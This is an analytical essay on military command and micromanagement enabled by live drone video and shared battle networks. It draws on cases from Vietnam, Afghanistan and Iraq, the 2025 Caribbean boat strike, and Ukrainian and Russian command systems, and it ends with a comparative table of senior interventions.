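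He also gave the scores himself, knowing how each operation had ended, and some are doubtful. The Son Tay raiders found no prisoners in the camp. Giboney counts the raid as a success because no American died, the North Vietnamese treated their prisoners better afterwards, and in his view it helped to restart the peace talks. Yet he counts Iran as a failure because the raid did not free the hostages. He checked that his conclusion would hold if Son Tay were counted as a draw or left out, but he did not test it with Son Tay as a failure, which would make the raid a well-commanded operation that failed because of bad intelligence.

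The last column is equally unreliable. Iran is marked "no" mainly because Carter kept the right to approve each stage. But the Congo rescue is marked "yes", even though it needed approval from two governments and the Belgian commander had to ask both for permission to continue. In the *Mayaguez* chapter, Giboney describes Ford as talking to the pilots himself, but Ford's messages passed through several people.

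Son Tay is still a useful case because Washington had the means and the motive to interfere. President Richard Nixon approved the raid in principle in September 1970 but postponed it beyond October. He was secretly asking China to help end the deadlock in the peace talks. Neither his defense secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs knew this, so only he could judge the timing. He then left the tactical decisions, including the final one to launch or cancel, to the task force commander, Brigadier General Leroy Manor. Two special circuits connected Manor's command post to the Pentagon, and the White House was to hear of every event within minutes. Neither the White House nor the Joint Chiefs sent Manor any messages during the raid.

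## Predator video in Afghanistan and Iraq

During the Iranian raid, President Carter had to wait for General Jones to telephone him with news. About twenty years later, the Predator let a general watch a battle on a screen from thousands of miles away. The Predator is an unmanned aircraft that can circle over one place for most of a day while its crew flies it by satellite, often from another continent. Its camera sends live video to the crew, and any headquarters with the right connection can watch it at the same time.

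A general watching Predator video sees what the person with the trigger sees and, as Singer points out, can take over the decision to shoot. Neither the battalion commanders flying over Vietnam nor Ford during the *Mayaguez* crisis had such a view.

Drones spread quickly. In 2003 a single drone supported the whole of V Corps, the Army's main force in the invasion of Iraq. A few years later the corps had about 700, most of them much smaller than a Predator. Cheap drones have since given even battalion headquarters in Ukraine a similar view.

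Enthusiasts around Donald Rumsfeld, who had returned as defense secretary in 2001, expected such networks to shift decisions to lower ranks. They thought that if every unit could see the whole battle, those ranks would need fewer orders and could use more initiative. Singer concluded from his interviews that experience with drones was so far proving them wrong.

### The strategic corporal and the tactical general

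In 1999 General Charles Krulak, the head of the Marine Corps, coined the term "strategic corporal". The Australian Army's reprint of Singer's article explains it as a junior member of the force whose training and authority let him make urgent decisions in a ground fight, and who is strategic because those decisions can affect the whole war. Singer emphasises the corporal's firepower, writing that a 20-year-old corporal can now call in air strikes that a 40-year-old colonel would once have directed.

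Singer presents his "tactical general" as the inverse of the "strategic corporal," who has gained some of a general's influence over the war. The tactical general can now make decisions that would otherwise fall to the corporal.

But if a corporal's mistake can turn a city or an ally against the war, his general has good reason to watch him closely. Krulak's solution was to prepare corporals to make good decisions. Live video let generals make those decisions themselves, which was quicker than training corporals.

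### Two hours and a bomb

Singer opens with a four-star general who proudly told him, without prompting, about a strike he had ordered. The general had watched a group of houses on Predator video for two hours. Two insurgent leaders slipped inside, and other men came and went with weapons in plain view. He concluded that the compound was a legitimate target and that any civilians there must have known what the armed men were using it for. He ordered the strike and also chose the size of the bomb.

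Singer interviewed this general in December 2007 and withholds his name, so nobody can check the story or find out whom the bomb killed. It is easy to believe, however, because another four-star general, Tommy Franks, published a similar one in his memoir, which *From Fog to Friction* (Snodgrass, 2012) cites. Franks commanded the war in Afghanistan from Tampa, Florida, where he spent hours watching a sport-utility vehicle on Predator video, then personally arranged for two Navy jets to drop 500-pound bombs on it.

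In a clearer case of interference, a special operations captain in Iraq was hunting for an insurgent who had escaped during a raid when a brigadier general radioed him. The general, who was watching Predator video in Baghdad, told him where to put his unit and even individual soldiers. In his notes, Singer identifies the source as Andrew Exum, whom he interviewed in April 2008.

That is a sergeant's job. The brigadier may have had useful information, since an overhead camera can show a man hiding behind a wall that blocks the searchers' view. But he could have told the captain where the man was and let the captain decide how to catch him. Singer does not report whether the searchers caught the man.

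Other officers had several seniors directing them at once. A battalion commander in Iraq told Singer that four generals, with twelve stars between them, instructed him on where to position his units during a battle. A Marine in Afghanistan received conflicting orders from three senior commanders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to do no more than patrol within five miles of his base. He took the town. This story comes from an anonymous Marine general, and Singer gives no separate source for the battalion commander's account.

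Singer writes that such examples "run rampant", but he does not say how many raids went ahead without interference. There may also be more cases than officers admit. In *Robots and the Rise of "Tactical Generals"* (2009), a shorter version of his argument, he says that people in the services are wary of discussing the subject because it could hurt their careers. That would explain the anonymity, but the stories are still hard to check.

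The stories are good evidence that senior officers used live video to make junior officers' decisions. They are weaker evidence of harm, because Singer rarely says what happened next. His best argument about harm, which applies regardless of how any one strike turned out, is that a general watching a house is doing a captain's job while his own work waits, because a captain cannot do it for him.

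Junior officers also lose practice at making decisions. A former Predator squadron commander, again anonymous, accepted that a general watching a wall of screens might rescue the situation the first time he stepped in. But he worried that a lieutenant would learn from this that the people in the rear know better. Twenty years later that lieutenant may be a general himself, with the authority to make hard decisions but little experience of making them.

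### What the picture leaves out

In March 2002, during Operation Anaconda, American troops fought Taliban and al-Qaeda forces in the Shah-i-Kot valley in eastern Afghanistan. Predators sent video of the fighting to bases and offices around the world. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the American ground forces, found this "disruptive" because officers from Tampa to the Pentagon felt able to take part in his battle. Officers at higher headquarters telephoned his staff to request information and offer suggestions. Some wanted details only because their own generals might ask about them at the morning briefing.

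Hagenbeck's complaint is some of the best evidence in Singer's article because he made it under his own name within weeks of the battle. He mostly describes questions and advice rather than orders. Headquarters had faced such demands in Vietnam and during the *Mayaguez* operation, but live video also led people with no part in the battle to ask questions.

These viewers also saw only a small piece of the battle. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated artillery and air support for Hagenbeck's division, said that video tended to "seduce" commanders into neglecting what the camera did not show, which was often more important. If a general sends his aircraft to the fight he can see on video, a platoon in worse trouble on the other side of the mountain may have to wait for them.

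Viewers can also misread what the camera does show. During Anaconda, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the original plan had put Americans there. Singer takes this from *Military Power*, a book by the political scientist Stephen Biddle. People filmed from high above are small figures without clear faces or uniforms, so viewers must use other information to identify them. Radioing the American unit to ask where its men were would probably have corrected the commanders' mistake, but another hour of the same video might not have.

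A general who watches for only an hour or two is especially likely to make this kind of mistake. Suppose the video shows a man digging beside a road at night. An analyst who has watched the same village for a month may know that farmers there open their irrigation ditches after dark, while the general may think the man is burying a bomb. As Singer notes, senior officers usually lack both this background and an analyst's training.

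Maps can mislead a general as well. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a system called Blue Force Tracker showed American units as blue icons on a large electronic map, along with the Iraqi units facing them. According to *Cobra II*, a history of the invasion that Singer cites, Franks saw no Iraqi units near several parts of V Corps, decided that these American troops were idle, and furiously reprimanded his land-forces commander. The troops were actually in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against many Saddam Fedayeen, irregular fighters whose teams were too small to appear on the map.

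Franks used the map to judge what battalions were doing that afternoon, but its scale was better suited to deciding where to send a division the following week. On a screen one metre high that shows the roughly 500 kilometres from Kuwait to Baghdad, each centimetre covers five kilometres. Even if every icon was in the right place, a battalion fighting for a bridge would look the same as one parked beside a road.

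Franks at least complained to the right person, his direct subordinate, who could tell him what was really happening. If he had bypassed that officer and ordered the "idle" units to advance, the mistake could have killed people.

The same systems also helped troops. Snodgrass, then a Navy officer at the Naval War College, describes how headquarters in Iraq could see the position of a unit under attack and send drones or manned aircraft. Directing such support was a senior commander's proper job, as it had been for commanders in helicopters over Vietnam. Snodgrass adds that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had settled into a fairly slow pace in familiar territory, against enemies who could do little to disrupt American communications. That gave generals the time and the means to intervene.

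### Who answers for the dead

The general who watched the compound thought the two hours were well spent. He would have to answer for it if the bomb killed civilians, so he wanted to be certain. General Wesley Clark gave a similar reason for how he ran NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999. According to Snodgrass, Clark bypassed two levels of command and even matched weapons to targets. Clark explained that he "would be held responsible" for the operation's success or failure.

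This defence has some merit. A bomb that kills a wedding party can turn a province against the war, and a lieutenant cannot judge how much of that risk the campaign can bear. There is also often time to ask when the target is a house, since it will not move, but a platoon under fire needs an answer at once.

But the general was equally responsible for every strike he did not watch. He could have set clear conditions for bombing a house and checked that his officers were applying them. He may also have learned little about civilians from his two hours of watching. The video showed armed men outside, but not how many children were inside. Even if the adults knew about the fighters, that would not have made them lawful targets.

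The armed forces turned the general's argument into rules. Before a planned strike, staff officers estimate how many civilians it will probably kill, and a higher estimate requires approval from someone more senior. During the 2003 invasion, air commanders needed Rumsfeld's permission for any planned strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. The rule still made a senior official answerable for the deaths, and it may have discouraged commanders from proposing worse strikes.

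A senior officer who follows such a rule is not micromanaging, but the rule itself can centralize decisions too much if he knows less than the officer asking or cannot answer in time.

Live video makes rules like this much easier to apply than they were under President Johnson, because an officer watching the Predator feed can see the target and reply within minutes. Replies did not always come that quickly. An Air Force officer in the Middle East told Singer that information that could have saved lives once "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours".

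Four of Singer's interviewees called the system "Mother, may I?", after a children's game in which players must ask permission before every step. Snodgrass argues that it teaches juniors to avoid risk and to keep asking for approval. General Mark Milley later tried to break this habit as Army chief of staff.

By 2013–14, special operations team leaders in Afghanistan also had to submit a detailed plan for approval before each ground mission. The process had some value, because experienced officers questioned the plans and corrected mistakes, and younger ones learned to judge risk. But a captain who knew a valley well had to convince people who had never been there.

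### The view from the field

Special operations officers in Afghanistan thought that even with better surveillance, their superiors could not see everything. One commander said that generals who involved themselves in tactics could not see all the terrain, and would ask why his men were not going a certain way when there was a cliff there.

A former team leader went further, saying that commanders might believe they had to be in the country to stay in control, but once a team was at an isolated post, they depended on it for nearly everything they knew. He said the team could tell them whatever it liked. This overstates the case a little, since drone video might expose a lie about where the team had been, though it could not show whether the team had won the trust of the local elders.

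Video was most useful for hunting particular people. General Stanley McChrystal's special operations task forces did much of this in Iraq and Afghanistan, and their staffs could watch raids on large screens and see the results immediately. Video was much less useful to officers who were trying to build up a village police force. They needed to know, for example, why a provincial politician kept an incompetent police chief in his job, and whether someone powerful wanted a weak man there.

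McChrystal went along on raids as well as watching the screens. He later wrote that he often learned more from how his men moved and from their mood than they could describe back at base. Some company commanders in Vietnam had wanted this kind of visit from their colonels.

Soldiers sometimes saw micromanagement where there may not have been any. When a visiting general asked one team exactly where it was going to put new protective barriers, its members thought he was wasting time on trivia. But he may have visited many posts and learned that he could judge how carefully a team had planned by asking a simple question. Subordinates have to guess at a senior's reasons, and frequent interference makes them more likely to assume the worst.

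Many officers answered to too many superiors. Some drone units launched their aircraft from a base in the Persian Gulf and piloted them over Iraq from Nevada. A colonel who had commanded such a unit told Singer that in these places "each commander thinks he's in control of you", which led to "power struggles galore". By mid-2014, people in Afghanistan were saying that the country had more American generals and admirals than Special Forces teams.

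One remedy is to put a single commander in charge and make everyone else go through him. McChrystal asked for this when he led a task force, because he wanted sole responsibility for all of its troops in the region. It would have helped Hagenbeck, whose unwanted callers were mostly outside his chain of command, and the Marine with three sets of orders. But a single commander can micromanage too, so it would not have helped the captain in Iraq if the brigadier was in the captain's chain of command.

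### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025 American special operations forces fired on a boat in the Caribbean that, according to the Trump administration, was carrying drugs and eleven "narco-terrorists". This was the first strike in a campaign that had killed at least 240 people by November 2026, according to *Hegseth calls boat strikes 'lawful' and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* (Roza, 2026). The first missile killed nine men. Two survivors climbed onto the overturned hull, and a second missile killed them. Two more missiles sank the wreckage.

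Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that he had authorized the first strike and watched it live, then gone to another meeting (Michigan Public, 2025). Asked about survivors, he said he had not personally seen any because the boat was on fire, and he blamed the "fog of war" (News From The States). He said he learned about the second strike a couple of hours later. President Donald Trump also said he had not known about it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

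Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered the second strike from Fort Bragg in North Carolina. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that the two men drifted for about 45 minutes while an aircraft filmed them. During that time Bradley asked his senior lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, whether he could legally attack them again. A lawmaker who attended a classified briefing told Turse that, by Bradley's account, Hamaguchi judged another strike lawful and nobody in the room objected. Her exact advice is not public.

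Accounts also differ on what Hegseth originally ordered. The Washington Post reported that he gave a spoken directive to kill everybody on board. Military officials testified that he gave no such order, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers see video of second strike on boat survivors*. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, still summed up the order as "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat", in Local 10's *Navy admiral says Hegseth didn't issue 'kill' order before secondary attack* (2025). If Smith is right, Bradley was completing a task Hegseth had given him, but killing the survivors was much more Bradley's own decision if the order did not cover everyone aboard. The White House said that Bradley had acted "within his authority and the law", according to Air Force Times (2025).

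People who saw the same video described it differently. An American official told PBS News Hour that Bradley and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained the decision to lawmakers by saying the men were still combatants, because their boat could still float, they still had drugs and a means of communication, and another boat was coming to rescue them. Smith saw two shirtless men clinging to a capsized boat that no longer worked. Five people familiar with the briefings told Turse that they took the men's waving as a call for help or an attempt to surrender, but an official said Bradley did not see it as a "two-arm surrender".

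The Pentagon's law of war manual treats shipwrecked people as helpless and calls attacking them dishonourable and inhumane. The two men seem to fit that category based on published descriptions, though the public has not seen the full video. Bradley went into the operation believing everyone aboard was an enemy fighter, which may have shaped how he interpreted the waving. His critics may also have been influenced by knowing the outcome.

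The brigadier in Baghdad had overruled a captain who could see more than he could, but Bradley had no American troops on the water, and the video was most of what anyone had to go on. He also had some time and a lawyer to consult, so it was reasonable for an officer of his rank to make the decision, though this did not ensure that he made it well.

Hegseth's conduct is harder to reconcile with the usual defence of close control. According to Truthout, he had wanted "to be the one to make the call" on the first strike and to be sure that it was right. The general who watched the compound could have given the same reason, but Hegseth left before the hardest decision that day. His part in the strike fits the historian Thomas Mahnken's remark, quoted by Snodgrass, that networks and live information have fostered "an odd mixture of disengagement and micromanagement" at the highest levels.

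Responsibility for the strike is still in dispute. In December 2025 Hegseth promised to share the unedited video with members of the armed services committees but refused to release it to the public (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth to Share Venezuela Boat Strike Video With More Lawmakers*, 2025). In an August 2026 report, the Pentagon claimed that the boat strikes had killed no civilians (Turse, *Total Whitewash*, 2026). On 9 November 2026 Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, filed articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of them over the boat strikes. Hegseth replied the next day that every operation had been lawful and that Trump had ordered each one before he did.

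## Drone feeds in Ukraine

Predator video reached relatively few headquarters because the aircraft were scarce and expensive. In Ukraine, an ordinary infantry battalion can have its own live view of the battle. Jared Martin, a former American intelligence analyst, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Decentralize or Defeat* (2026) that a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, costs about $30 million, while one of the better small drones on the Ukrainian front costs about $2,000. At those prices, one Reaper costs as much as 15,000 small drones. A Ukrainian battalion has roughly a platoon or company of drone operators, and a brigade has a battalion of them, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Dynamic Support Relationships*.

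Video from these drones can show individual soldiers, and it goes straight to the officers who command the fight. In a basement north of Kharkiv, a battalion commander who goes by "Thunder" told the German broadcaster DW that if the enemy gets close to his positions, "we've overlooked something somewhere". Near Pokrovsk, a duty officer in another brigade told GPB, an American public broadcaster, that he watches 16 to 18 drone feeds at once. Both men were following fights at their own level of command. But officers much further from the front can also watch the same video through a software system called Delta.

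### Who sees and who orders

Volunteers began Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. The Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023, and the whole defence sector, from the army to the border guards, had officially adopted it by August 2024. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that users add more than 600,000 enemy objects to the map every month. Vezha ("tower"), the part of Delta that carries live video, started as one territorial defence battalion's own project. The developers brought it into Delta in 2024 and then set out to support thousands of simultaneous broadcasts, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*.

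James Andreasen, an American Army helicopter instructor, spent six months with the group that runs military assistance to Ukraine. In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, he describes how Delta can turn one crew's video into another crew's target:

1. A reconnaissance crew's video enters Vezha, and an AI program called Avengers marks a probable vehicle in it.
2. A person checks the image, labels the vehicle and publishes it on the Delta map with its coordinates, the time and the name of whoever reported it.
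3. Everyone with access to that layer of the map sees the vehicle at the same moment. A strike crew that wants to know whether it is still moving can message the reconnaissance crew directly.
4. A crew with a suitable weapon attacks, using authority that the local commander delegated beforehand.

Andreasen writes that in the U.S. Army, the report would usually go up to an intelligence section and a headquarters, and the order to fire would come back down. The vehicle could drive away in the meantime.

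| Who | What they can see | What they normally decide |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crew | Its own video and the shared map | What to report, and whether to strike within its delegated authority |
| Commander responsible for the area | The map and the video streams that matter to his fight | Which targets to attack, and with which of the available weapons |
| Higher headquarters | The map and any streams open to it | Priorities, boundaries and restrictions |

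Delta gives different levels of command different permissions, and the owner of a video stream controls who can watch it. These controls protect well against spies but do little to keep out a superior, since a general can order a brigade to share its video. Higher headquarters can also redirect a fight whenever they like, so the division of labour in the table depends on their restraint.

### Strikes without asking

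Senior commanders often leave the fight to lower-level units. Martin writes that platoons and companies find, strike and assess targets within minutes without going through higher headquarters. Russian jamming gives them another reason to act alone, because crews have to assume they will lose contact at critical moments. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025) describes a drone regiment that let a man with a humanities background run a command post. He had joined the army the year before with no military training and did not yet have an officer's rank.

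Andreasen also describes an exercise in Germany in which a platoon-sized Ukrainian group stopped an American armoured brigade. He credits shared information and delegated authority. But the Ukrainians also had years of drone experience that the Americans lacked, so the exercise does not show how much delegation contributed. Martin and Andreasen both want the U.S. Army to change, and Andreasen wants it to license Delta. Andreasen's account is the stronger evidence because he saw parts of the system in use.

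Local control also has drawbacks. Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company in the Ukrainian army until 2025, complained that drone crews concentrated on Russian infantry at the front and left supply lines 20 to 40 kilometres back almost untouched. Gusiev summarizes the dispute in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*. O'Leary blamed the high command, which awarded units points for hitting infantry. Robert Brovdi, who heads Ukraine's drone forces, replied that his units worked for the corps commanders, all of whom asked for strikes on infantry. As a result, his crews hit targets at an average depth of 1.44 kilometres. His plan called for infantry to make up 30 percent of the targets, but they made up 39 percent.

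Each corps commander reasonably focused on the Russians in front of him, but their combined requests left few drones for anything further back. A higher headquarters that reserved some crews for supply lines would be doing its proper job. Another officer in the dispute said that jamming kept most of the drones from reaching that far, so reserving crews might not have helped much in this case.

### The complaints against Syrskyi

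Ukrainian commanders had much less freedom in holding ground than in striking targets. Kyrylenko and Romanenko (2025) reported in *Micromanagement by General Staff and Commander-in-Chief Syrskyi is hindering effective command* that General Oleksandr Syrskyi, who became commander-in-chief in February 2024, tried to control everything from the choice of a brigade commander to the placement of an infantry position. A source in the defence forces told them that the General Staff was sending coordinates for squad positions and warning that anyone who did not put a squad there would face criminal liability. The source said this was a job for "a platoon commander at most".

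Kyrylenko and Romanenko also report that Syrskyi rejected a proposal to rearrange the defensive line near Kostiantynivka, which would have freed troops for a more threatened area. They say his interference slowed urgent decisions and weakened Ukraine's positions.

Deciding where to shorten a line and how to use the spare troops is a senior commander's job, so Syrskyi was not micromanaging, though he may have been wrong about Kostiantynivka. Sending coordinates for a squad clearly is micromanagement. It was probably over-centralization as well, because a platoon leader can see whether a spot has cover, and the threat of prosecution would discourage him from choosing a better one fifty metres away.

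The evidence for the squad coordinates comes from one anonymous source. The report also appeared the day after Major General Mykhailo Drapatyi resigned as head of the ground forces. He was on cold terms with Syrskyi, so his supporters had a reason to talk to journalists. But other officers made similar complaints under their own names. In the Kyiv Independent's *As Ukraine's fate hangs in the balance*, Anatolii Kozel, who led a brigade for eight months in 2024, described daily orders to advance and retake lost positions, and said that superiors replaced brigade commanders who objected. In May 2025 Major Oleksandr Shyrshyn, another brigade commander, complained on television about "stupid missions" in Russia's Kursk region. CEPA's *Ukraine's New Generals Battle the Old System* quotes him, along with an unnamed commander who had to justify in writing any extra artillery shells he fired to prevent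 an attack.

In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, openly accused Syrskyi of micromanagement. According to Meduza's *Why Ukraine's military shake-up is really a fight over how to win* (2026), he said that Syrskyi meddled in field commanders' decisions and replaced officers who disagreed with him. Fedorov was not a neutral witness, because he had been fighting Syrskyi over their respective powers.

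The General Staff told the Kyiv Independent that it did not punish commanders simply for losing positions, though it might investigate those who concealed a loss. Syrskyi answered Fedorov in a statement, which Korabelov.info's *I'm not cultivating an image and I have no political ambitions* (2026) summarizes. "A million-strong army is not run on WhatsApp," he wrote. He said he commanded through headquarters, orders and the responsibility of commanders on the ground, and that he had given corps commanders new powers, including the power to transfer soldiers within their corps. This delegated real authority over personnel, but the complaint was about who chose the positions.

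Oleksandr Bakulin, a corps commander, defended Syrskyi in an interview with hromadske, a Ukrainian news outlet, saying he had asked Syrskyi for permission to withdraw troops three times in the entire war and Syrskyi had agreed every time. This counts against the claim that Syrskyi never gave up ground, but it also shows that a senior commander felt he had to ask. A press report from July 2026, *A Mandate for Change and a Monumental Test*, likewise says that the General Staff had to approve changes of tactics and withdrawals from compromised positions.

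### Old habits and new cameras

None of these complaints describes a general giving orders while watching a drone feed. The General Staff could have sent its coordinates by telegraph, just as President Johnson could have controlled the bombing of North Vietnam by courier. Ukrainian officers mostly blame a "Soviet" command culture that predates the drones. Junior commanders used their initiative freely in the 2022 Kharkiv counteroffensive, but officers told CEPA that the old habits returned after the front stabilized.

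False reporting is one of those habits. Commanders hid the loss of a position because they feared an order to retake it. Bohdan Krotevych, then chief of staff of the Azov Brigade, once reported that artillery had destroyed a position, and a senior officer asked him to send the report a day or more later. The officer's sector had already reported 25 lost positions, compared with 20 in the neighbouring sector, and he was afraid of looking worse.

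Such lies killed people. A company commander known as Veter heard that four National Guardsmen were holding a position, and he sent four men to reinforce them. His men found only two Guardsmen there, one of whom could not walk. Russian artillery later flattened the position, and all the men there went missing, including Veter's brother. Veter says he might have planned the operation very differently if he had known the truth.

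Syrskyi knew he was getting false reports and used drones to check them. In Ukrinform's *CinC Syrskyi on communication at front*, he says the drone forces watched the entire front line and knew whether soldiers were at their positions. Gwara Media's *Syrskyi admits that he sometimes receives false reports from frontline* reports that he also consulted DeepState, a public map of the war that independent analysts maintain.

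Checking was sensible, because a unit that secretly abandons a trench exposes its neighbours to attack from the side. But a general who distrusts his officers and can see their trenches may also start telling them which trenches to occupy. This could plausibly explain the squad coordinates, though no evidence directly connects them to video. The officers lied because they feared what would happen if they told the truth, and more cameras would not have removed that fear.

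### Army corps and a new commander-in-chief

Until 2025 Ukraine ran most of the front through temporary headquarters that had no permanent brigades. Officers told the Kyiv Independent that these headquarters mainly enforced bad orders from above. One newly arrived commander invited Krotevych to be honest with him. After his own superior scolded him, the commander came back, apologized and said they would have to do things the old way.

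Ukraine then began to replace the temporary groups with army corps. A corps commander who keeps the same brigades can learn whose reports to trust, which American colonels in Vietnam rarely had time to do. But when Fedorov became minister in early 2026, each corps's brigades were scattered along the front, which was "massively complicating command", according to RUSI's *The Dismissal of Ukraine's Defence Minister*. He wanted to bring each corps's brigades together.

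Fedorov's dismissal that July set off large street protests. On 21 July Zelensky replaced Syrskyi with Drapatyi (OSW, *Change of commander-in-chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine*, 2026). In September Drapatyi cancelled more than 30 old General Staff orders. By October the deputy commander of the Third Army Corps was saying that unnecessary meetings, paperwork and logs were starting to disappear "little by little" (NV, *Drapatyi cuts unnecessary meetings, paperwork and reporting requirements*, 2026). *Ukraine's new top commander is pushing to unwind a Soviet-inherited command model* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Drapatyi also wants experienced sergeants to have real authority. *Ukraine's military leadership shake-up* (Mukhina, 2026) quotes the front-line officer Yurii Butusov as saying that Drapatyi is loosening one-man command and asking for fewer reports, but that gaps remain.

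These changes save officers' time, but they matter less than letting a brigade commander give up a trench without asking Kyiv, which is much harder for a commander-in-chief to allow. Ukraine also replaced 56 commanders at brigade level and above between August and early November, according to NV's *Drapatyi replaced 56 senior commanders in 3 months* (2026). That may have brought in people who use their initiative, but it is not evidence of delegation, and Syrskyi's critics had accused him of removing commanders to get rid of dissenters.

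Ukraine's position at the front has improved under Drapatyi. Terajima (2026), in *100 days in, what changed for Ukraine's soldiers under Commander-in-Chief Drapatyi?*, describes Ukrainian forces regaining ground in the north of Donetsk Oblast. But Russia's advance had already slowed considerably before Drapatyi took over, so it is too early to credit his style of command.

### Russian command software

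Russia has spent more than twenty years trying to build a single automated command system linking its strategic leadership to its tactical units. It has not produced one that works at the front, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which draws on Russian military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels. The state institutes in charge were used to designing missiles and other hardware, and they still collected software requirements largely through paper questionnaires.

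Russian troops improvised with commercial software, streaming drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Many kept using it after Russia banned it in 2024. They also relied on a navigation app for hikers until a doctored version spread in early 2025 and leaked their locations.

The Russian military has since put more effort into software for specific tactical jobs. With Glaz/Groza, a drone operator places a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the guns. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. CSIS reports that this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. Even so, Russian military scholars estimated in early 2025 that Russia was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine.

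Faster software at the front does not necessarily give junior soldiers more say. According to Trench Art (2025), battalions or brigades control most small Russian surveillance drones, and their headquarters watch the video and give the attacking infantry directions by radio. This resembles the squad leader in the sky, although a small group of soldiers crossing a wide no-man's-land may welcome directions from someone who can see what is ahead.

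The Russian Defence Ministry is also building a central database of drone footage that links each operator's video to a personal number. This lets instructors follow a pilot's progress and makes it hard for pilots to invent successes. It also gives senior officers an unusually detailed view of very junior soldiers, and a better check on false reports than Ukraine's commanders had in 2024. CSIS describes the database as a tool for training, analysis and developing AI, so it is not evidence that Moscow directs individual pilots.

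### When the enemy can find the headquarters

The North Vietnamese could listen to American radio traffic. Russia and Ukraine can also trace transmissions to a headquarters and strike it with long-range weapons. In a 2023 essay for CEPA, Jan Kallberg, a former scientist at the U.S. Army's cyber institute, wrote that micromanagement had become "punishable by death". A commander who watches a fight by video and keeps radioing detailed orders gives the enemy many transmissions to trace. A regimental command post usually holds 12 to 15 officers, so one hit can kill most of a regiment's leadership. Kallberg wrote that some Russian regiments were already on their third or fourth set of leaders.

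He also cites an online count of Russian officers confirmed killed, which had reached 603 for the rank of major and above. These deaths show that commanding in Ukraine was dangerous, but not that micromanagers died more often than other officers. Kallberg says that most of the officers died when the enemy found their command posts, but gives no breakdown. Even a headquarters that doesn't micromanage its captains has to transmit to arrange artillery fire and supplies, which can reveal its position.

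Kallberg thought the age of the commander with live drone video was over. Ukraine instead expanded its video network and made its command posts smaller, putting them in places such as basements and houses with blacked-out windows. Delta's servers are abroad, and Starlink satellite terminals connect the front to them, so an officer can watch drone video from far beyond artillery range.

The danger therefore discourages micromanagers near the front more than those far from it. A colonel a few kilometres from the Russians has a strong reason to keep his messages short. An officer in Kyiv takes hardly any extra risk by asking for another report, but the company that answers may have to transmit from the front.

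### The West Point essays

The U.S. Army is developing its own shared system, Next Generation Command and Control, which combines artillery, intelligence, movement, supply and airspace on one network. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Major C. Wayne Culbreth warns that it could tempt senior officers to act as "general squad leaders". A brigade commander has a staff of about 150 to interpret drone video on large screens. The commander may also be able to type instructions directly to the tablet of a captain or lieutenant who is in a basement under shellfire.

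Culbreth thinks the system could hinder the captain even if nobody gives him orders. If new software cuts the time between spotting a target and striking it from ten minutes to thirty seconds, but the captain now has to follow six chats and three video feeds, his company may end up slower overall. Culbreth wants the Army to measure this mental load as carefully as it measures speed, and to set the software's permissions to match its rules about who may direct whom. He would also use AI to hide video irrelevant to the captain's task.

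Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military, warns of "technologically enabled micromanagement" in another essay for the Modern War Institute. In his main example, from 1915, the Russian regimental commander Aleksandr Svechin had begun withdrawing hours before he received an order to hold his position. His division reprimanded him in writing. When Svechin confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of the withdrawal and had sent the reprimand mainly to protect his headquarters in a dispute with another formation. A faster link would have delivered the order in time, but it would not have stopped the headquarters from trying to protect itself. The officer who wanted Krotevych to delay his bad news had a similar motive.

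Neither essay measures how often officers with such software interfere. Culbreth is developing AI tools for tactical commanders, and McDermott has just translated Svechin's memoir, so both have reasons to emphasize the problem. Andreasen saw Ukrainians use similar software while leaving decisions to local commanders, which suggests that interference is not inevitable. To test the warning, the Army could count the orders that skip an echelon in the exercises where it is already trying out the new system, and check how many helped.

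## Why better links move decisions upward, and when that does harm

Without such a count, the best way to find out why seniors take over juniors' decisions is to compare the cases that left some record. In the table below, "steps down" means the number of levels between the person who intervened and the person whose decision he took over. The numbers for presidents and for Ukraine are approximate.

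| Case | Who intervened | Link | Steps down | Motive | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A squad's ambush, Vietnam | Battalion commander | Radio | 3 | Unknown | Unknown | One interview, years later |
| Cuban blockade, 1962 | Kennedy | Messages to the fleet | 5 | Fear of nuclear war, distrust of the Navy | The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, perhaps for other reasons | Good on his control, poor on the telephone to the destroyer |
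| Bombing of North Vietnam | Johnson | Weekly list of targets | 4 | Fear of a wider war, bargaining with Hanoi | No wider war, but time for North Vietnam to build air defences | Good |
| Saigon embassy, 1975 | Ford and Kissinger | Relayed messages | 4 | Wish to end the airlift, doubts about the embassy's figures | 420 people left behind | Good, since messages survive |
| Boats leaving Koh Tang, 1975 | Ford | Voice conference | 5 | Fear of a hostage crisis | Pilots held their fire and Ford changed his mind | Good |
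| Withdrawal from Koh Tang, 1975 | Ford | Voice conference | 5 | The crew was safe | Someone reversed the order in time | Fairly good |
| Strike on a compound | Four-star general | Predator video | Several | Responsibility for civilian deaths | Unknown | His own account, without his name |
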